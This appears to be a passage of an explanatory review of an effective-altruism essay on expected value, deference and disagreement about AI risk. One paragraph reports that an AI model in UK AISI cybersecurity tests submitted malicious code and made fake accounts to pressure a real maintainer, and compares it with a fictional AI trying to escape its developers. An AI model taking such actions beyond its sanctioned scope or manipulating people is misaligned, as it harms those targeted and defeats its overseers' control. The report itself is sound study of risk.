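You can partly check whether a method is reliable without knowing the right answer. Stepping on a bathroom scale twice can show that it is unreliable, even if you don't know your true weight. Carlsmith learned something similar about his estimate of AI risk when it moved with his mood. But a scale that always reads ten kilos too heavy will pass that test. And even if you know the scale is bad, guessing your weight by looking in the mirror may be no better.

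Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, develops a similar idea, and credits Violet Hour's essay with discussing a very similar one. EAs often talk about "the" expected value of a project as though it were a fact to discover, although for a Bayesian it depends on someone's credences. Clifton suggests reading this as the expected value that an ideal version of ourselves would assign. This ideal agent has the same evidence as we do, but reasons vastly better and considers every hypothesis. We don't know what it would conclude, but we can have beliefs about that. Clifton's principle, Ideal Reflection, is that these beliefs should settle our comparisons:

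E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E∗[X]] > E[E∗[Y]]

X and Y are unknown quantities, such as total welfare under two different projects. E is your expectation and E∗ is the ideal agent's. The principle compares projects because people can often say which of two they expect to be better even when they can't put a number on either.

Suppose your model gives a speculative project a value of 100 and malaria nets a value of 10. You think the ideal agent is equally likely to agree about the project or to have noticed a side effect that lowers the project's value to −120. On average, you expect it to value the project at −10. If you think it would agree with you about the nets, you should choose the nets.

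Ideal Reflection therefore gives people a principled way to act on their doubts, but it still relies on the judgement they doubt. The even chance in the example is their own guess, and the principle gives no reason to think people are better at guessing what an ideal agent would think than at guessing how well a project would work. It doesn't block the mugger's argument either. If you think there's a 1% chance that the ideal agent would value a project at 10²⁰, and that it would otherwise value it at zero, your expectation is 10¹⁸, which is still enough to outweigh the alternatives.

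Clifton acknowledges other problems. Someone has to specify the ideal, including how the agent chooses its priors, and Carlsmith has argued that there's probably no uniquely right way to idealise a person's reasoning. People who consistently asked what such an agent would think might also become far more uncertain about the overall effects of their actions. Clifton thinks this is a good argument that we should be "clueless", with beliefs too indeterminate for us to tell which option is better. That would be awkward for the fourth norm, because the traveller left the aliens to go back to biosecurity, and someone who is clueless about both has no reason to think that was an improvement.

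Violet Hour's own answer in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* is that people get off the Crazy Train where they no longer have reason to trust their state space. Past that point, explicit estimates of expected value may be uninformative. Violet Hour now thinks that getting off there is the right response rather than a squeamish failure to follow an argument through, and that it doesn't need to be justified by an improved version of expected value theory.

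This avoids the circle, because Violet Hour no longer has to show that stopping does better *in expectation*. It also gives some idea of where to stop. Violet Hour is willing to rely on forecasting platforms for near-term questions about wars, because some forecasters have good track records on them and the forces behind past wars will probably drive future ones. Violet Hour is sceptical of most forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), because it's unclear that the same skill carries over. By this standard, you should stop trusting the numbers at AGI timelines, which many longtermists use them for, long before you reach infinite universes. The standard doesn't settle what to do once you stop calculating.

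### AI spending since the essay

Part of Violet Hour's 15AI story, set in 2028, happened in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the tests. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), a model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Like 15AI, the model had no body and tried to manipulate a stranger online, but it was taking part in a hacking test, whereas 15AI was trying to escape its developers.

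If Violet Hour's hunch is right, EAs should become more willing to commit fully to AI as evidence like this builds up. Two organisations the essay discusses have moved in that direction, although both started doing so before the July incident.

In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and wanted to act before laws and norms were in place. It called the change a bet that was right "in expectation" and said its values hadn't changed. It later replaced the announcement's original phrase "AGI by 2030" with "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive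 between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it has kept the strategy.

This is one organisation choosing a speciality, though it resembles the total commitment that the fourth norm warns against. 80,000 Hours said it was glad that other groups give career advice on animal welfare and other causes, and saw room for a new group covering biosecurity and nuclear security.

The funders' budgets are a better test. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organization on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The organization's president, Emily Oehlsen, explains that transformative AI may come sooner than many experts expected, and that the field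 should prepare for a possible wave of new donations.

But funding for global health is growing too. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced money that brings Coefficient Giving's total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. That includes $1 billion in 2026, about as much as AI is getting. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also announced its largest grant ever, $276 million together with GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. So the biggest funder on the Crazy Train is spending more on AI, at the far end of the line, while also making its largest single grant to global health, the first stop.

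Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early AI grants "felt highly speculative at the time". He was sceptical that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but changed his outlook as AI kept improving. That fits Violet Hour's account, in which people commit more once they can see what they're dealing with. It fits utilistrutil's account equally well, because faster progress raises the probability of danger soon. Berger adds that by early 2025 better AI systems were making hands-on safety research more tractable, which increases the expected value of funding it.

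Separating the two explanations requires a case where a danger became easier to see but the best projects against it didn't become more valuable. Violet Hour could stipulate that for 15AI, but in reality the evidence, the estimated risk, the usefulness of safety research and the available funding have all increased together since 2022.

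## Why outsiders doubt the priority given to AI risk, and whose judgement to trust

The essay ends with a case study comparing AI risk with climate change. Longtermists generally agree with other scientifically informed people that climate change is serious, but most think AGI is more pressing. Many outsiders are uncomfortable with that ranking.

Longtermists think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely and other people don't, but Violet Hour thinks this difference doesn't fully explain why outsiders doubt the priority given to AI risk. Uncertainty alone can't explain it either, because climate models are also imprecise. But climate scientists have measured the warming and agree on its cause, whereas in 2022 the case for AI risk relied on theories about machines that nobody had built.

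Suppose you think your town has a 5% chance of flooding next year, because it has flooded in five of the past hundred years. A friend then gives you a six-step argument for some equally bad disaster. You can't find a flaw in it, so you give that disaster a 5% chance too. You might still pay for flood defences and do nothing about your friend's disaster, because you trust the first estimate more.

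Each step of the case for AI risk needs a kind of trust that outsiders may not have:

| What the case for AI risk asks people to do | Norm it relies on |
|---|---|
| Consider possibilities that a hard-nosed scientist might ignore, such as humans losing control of a far more capable AI | Speculative reasoning is worth doing |
| Express their uncertainty about these possibilities as probabilities | If it's worth doing, it's worth doing with made-up numbers |
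| Let those probabilities influence careers and grants, even though data is scarce | Explicit credences are accurate enough to act on |

The case for prioritising AI risk doesn't need the fourth norm, which is only about when to stop. An outsider could reasonably ask why that norm didn't stop longtermists here, since the case was speculative. Violet Hour would presumably answer that few longtermists wanted to spend *everything* on AI.

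Violet Hour advises EA to argue openly for its way of reasoning and to write down the informal procedures it uses to make decisions. This seems sensible, because a more careful estimate of one of Carlsmith's six steps won't persuade someone who dismisses the whole topic as science fiction.

The case study leaves out a simpler reason for the disagreement, though. EA funders also consider how neglected a problem is, and climate change gets far more money than AI safety. A longtermist could expect climate change to do more harm and still think the next dollar should go to AI. An outsider who asks only which problem is bigger would choose climate change, even if they agree about all the evidence.

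### Do surveys report real beliefs?

Machine-learning researchers are a good test of the idea that people's credences explain their priorities. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the EA Forum, cites a mid-2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two major conferences. Of those who replied, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-term effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Yet the field didn't act as if half its members thought their work might end in catastrophe.

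The post attributes outsiders' doubts about prioritising AI risk partly to confusion about what it means to be conservative. When you forecast a toll bridge's revenue, the conservative assumption is that few cars will use it, but when you design the bridge, it is that many heavy trucks will. By this reasoning, researchers who predict modest effects from AI are being cautious in the first sense, when they should prepare for large effects, as the bridge's designer prepares for heavy trucks.

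Violet Hour replied that many of these researchers probably don't hold a belief that matches the number they gave in the survey. They have a "conservative epistemology", which means they doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct data. Thorstad is fairly conservative in this sense, and a lab scientist with little patience for philosophy is more so. Extinction from AGI isn't among the possibilities such people consider. They'll give a number if asked for one in a survey, but it won't affect what they do.

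Violet Hour contrasts this with the early advice on masks during COVID. Many experts said there was no good evidence that masks worked, and didn't suggest wearing them anyway. They had considered the possibility that masks might help, so it's fair to criticise them for a bad decision. Many machine-learning researchers haven't yet reached a decision about extinction.

Violet Hour also points out that only about 17% of the people invited answered the survey, and that those who did may have been unusually worried. The post cites another survey, in which 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics gave double-digit odds that AI would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. Violet Hour compares this to polling philosophers of religion to find out whether most philosophers believe in God.

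One detail of the 2022 survey slightly favours Violet Hour's account. The survey asked for the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, and for the chance that humans lose control of AI and go extinct or are permanently disempowered as a result. About as many researchers answered 10% or more to the second question as to the first. Losing control is only one way AI could turn out extremely badly, so you'd expect researchers to give it lower odds. This resembles Jadagul's two answers of 98%. But it's thin evidence, because someone who answered 30% to the broad question and 15% to the narrow one would count as 10% or more both times.

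The account is also hard to test, because Violet Hour can treat a low number as disbelief and a high number as not expressing a belief at all. Inaction doesn't settle whether someone holds the belief, since many people smoke while sincerely believing that it might kill them.

### Sceptics who considered the arguments

A better test is to give sceptics a lot of time with the arguments and see what they still disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict important events, has done this twice.

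*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament for specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much.

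Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

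Their explanation competes with Violet Hour's, since it attributes the disagreement to bias. The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, though, because anyone who thinks the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet should be more worried about 2100 than about next year. Misjudging how worried other people are is stronger evidence.

The institute then brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in EA. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an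 adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
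| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Even the small movement towards each other may not have come from the discussion, because many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they updated.

The institute found moderate evidence that the groups had tried hard enough and understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader objected that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers had the same dispute with him about framing.

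Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. One of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, on average, when the answer arrives in 2030. The groups disagreed more about four other things:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans at everything relevant
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult for an advanced AI
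- how well society will respond to the danger

The two groups also had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. The sceptics said they would become more concerned if a testing group such as METR showed that AI could do dangerous things like copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

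This supports Violet Hour's view that people disagree about which kinds of evidence to trust. But the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.12%, so they were willing to follow the first two norms. They also don't fit the account of people who never consider extinction. Their disagreement with the concerned group is closest to the third norm, about whether such reasoning is accurate enough to act on.

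The simpler explanation is also partly right, because a 20% risk is more than 160 times as large as a 0.12% risk, and a gap that big could easily lead to different priorities. The groups' attitudes to theoretical arguments may help explain why their credences are so far apart.

Yet 0.12% is too high to ignore. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive today, a 0.12% chance of it would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths, and many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. So a low credence doesn't explain why an outsider with a similar estimate would ignore AI risk entirely, though Violet Hour's account might.

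Readers of the study questioned this interpretation. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, which could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who expects the future to differ sharply from the past needs a longer argument to explain why. On that view, people would rely on theory because they're worried about AI, rather than the other way round. The study can't settle this because it had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. Its sceptics were also unusual outsiders, since superforecasters are much more comfortable with probabilities than most people who doubt AI risk.

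### Whose forecasts to trust

If eight weeks of argument don't produce agreement, one option is to work out who is more reliable and adopt their view. The essay says little about such deference. Its traveller on the Crazy Train gives some weight to strange decision theories because experts hold them, and in a footnote Violet Hour asks how a non-expert could be confident of being more reliable than people who devote their lives to the question. That's a good reason for humility, but it doesn't settle what to do when superforecasters and AI specialists disagree and both have some claim to be the experts.

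*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* says more about when to trust forecasters. Violet Hour would trust good short-range forecasters on distant questions if we understood *why* they are good and had reason to think that distant events work in similar ways. We expect rain to keep making pavements wet because we know how it does so, and not only because it always has. Violet Hour thinks that without a similar explanation of forecasting skill, we can only hope that the skill carries over to distant questions.

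Violet Hour would therefore rather people deferred to someone's model of the world than to their date for AGI. If you adopt a friend's guess of 2040 without knowing the reasons for it, you won't know which events should change your mind. In a later comment, Violet Hour adds that a surprising prediction can be a reason to consider someone's views more closely. By this reasoning, if you've come to think that AI risk matters, you should look carefully at the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was worried about it much earlier. You might even defer to him somewhat if you can't explain both his foresight and the mistakes you think he's making.

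Some forecasts can now be scored. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%.

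The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, however, which weakens the case for trusting them. Direct air capture removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Green hydrogen also cost more than either group predicted, and the specialists had expected its cost to fall further than the superforecasters had. The specialists expected faster progress in both fields, and were more accurate in the one where progress was fast.

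The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. So far, Violet Hour was right to doubt that you can use people's short-range records to decide whom to believe about extinction.

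More recent forecasts show a similar pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. You'd have done pretty well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd, who was president of 80,000 Hours when the essay appeared, had also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him of believing the hype.

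Some people did expect AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario is close to what Violet Hour asked for because it gives a story about how AI will develop, so readers can check which parts are going wrong instead of just learning that a date was too early.

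These results are a good reason to trust AI specialists over superforecasters about how fast AI will improve. They also count somewhat against the views of the sceptics in the 2023 study, whose median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was four centuries later than the concerned group's. But both groups already expected powerful AI by 2100. Fast progress doesn't settle their disagreements about whether such systems will have dangerous goals or how well society will respond, and those disagreements matter a lot for the risk of extinction.

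### What FTX shows about judgement

Tyler Cowen's argument about FTX is also about deference, because it gives outsiders a reason not to trust longtermists about existential risk. Scott Alexander answered it with his parody about the climatologist. The AI researcher Katja Grace made a related objection, that "managing tail risks" is too broad a category to be useful.

In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, Violet Hour thinks Cowen is talking about shrewd judgement, the skill of deciding which possibilities deserve attention at all. Longtermists need more of it than a climatologist does. Violet Hour adds that some other communities would have been warier of a man who made a fortune in crypto so quickly.

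Even so, longtermists' failure to spot the fraud at FTX is only weak evidence about their judgement. Suppose you think it's 50% likely that they have good judgement. Professional investors missed the fraud too, so suppose that 80% of groups with good judgement would have missed it, and 95% of groups with poor judgement. Learning that longtermists missed it should lower your estimate from 50% to about 46%. The drop would be bigger if you assumed that groups with good judgement would usually have spotted the fraud, but then you would have to explain why so many investors didn't.

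Cowen's argument also supports scepticism about AI risk less than it might seem to. The people around the Future Fund overlooked a real danger, whereas a sceptic needs to show that longtermists see dangers that aren't real. If longtermists tend to overlook dangers, the world may be more dangerous than they think. Violet Hour draws the more modest and more plausible conclusion that FTX is a reason to suspect that longtermists' list of possibilities is missing something important, though it doesn't show that any particular estimate of existential risk is wrong.

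### Outside opinion since 2022

Violet Hour noticed in 2022 that people inside and outside EA were becoming more concerned about AI. By September 2026, the subject seemed much less exotic to outsiders. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes warnings of extinction "breaking into the mainstream" after AI researchers publicly acknowledged that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025 gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

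So made-up numbers about AI are no longer peculiar to EA. But these have the same problem as the survey answers. "Really, really badly" could mean many things besides extinction, and it's hard to tell how much either man's number affects what he does. Both also run AI companies, so they aren't the sceptical outsiders whose doubts the essay tries to explain.

Those sceptics still exist. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes an article by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who attended NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Reisner found that many people there talked in grand terms about the risks of a hypothetical AGI and overlooked more mundane harms. He complained that "imagined" problems dominate public conversation about AI, while many developers are thinking about tangible ones. Violet Hour set out to explain why someone like Reisner can hear the arguments and still not think speculative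 dangers should come first.
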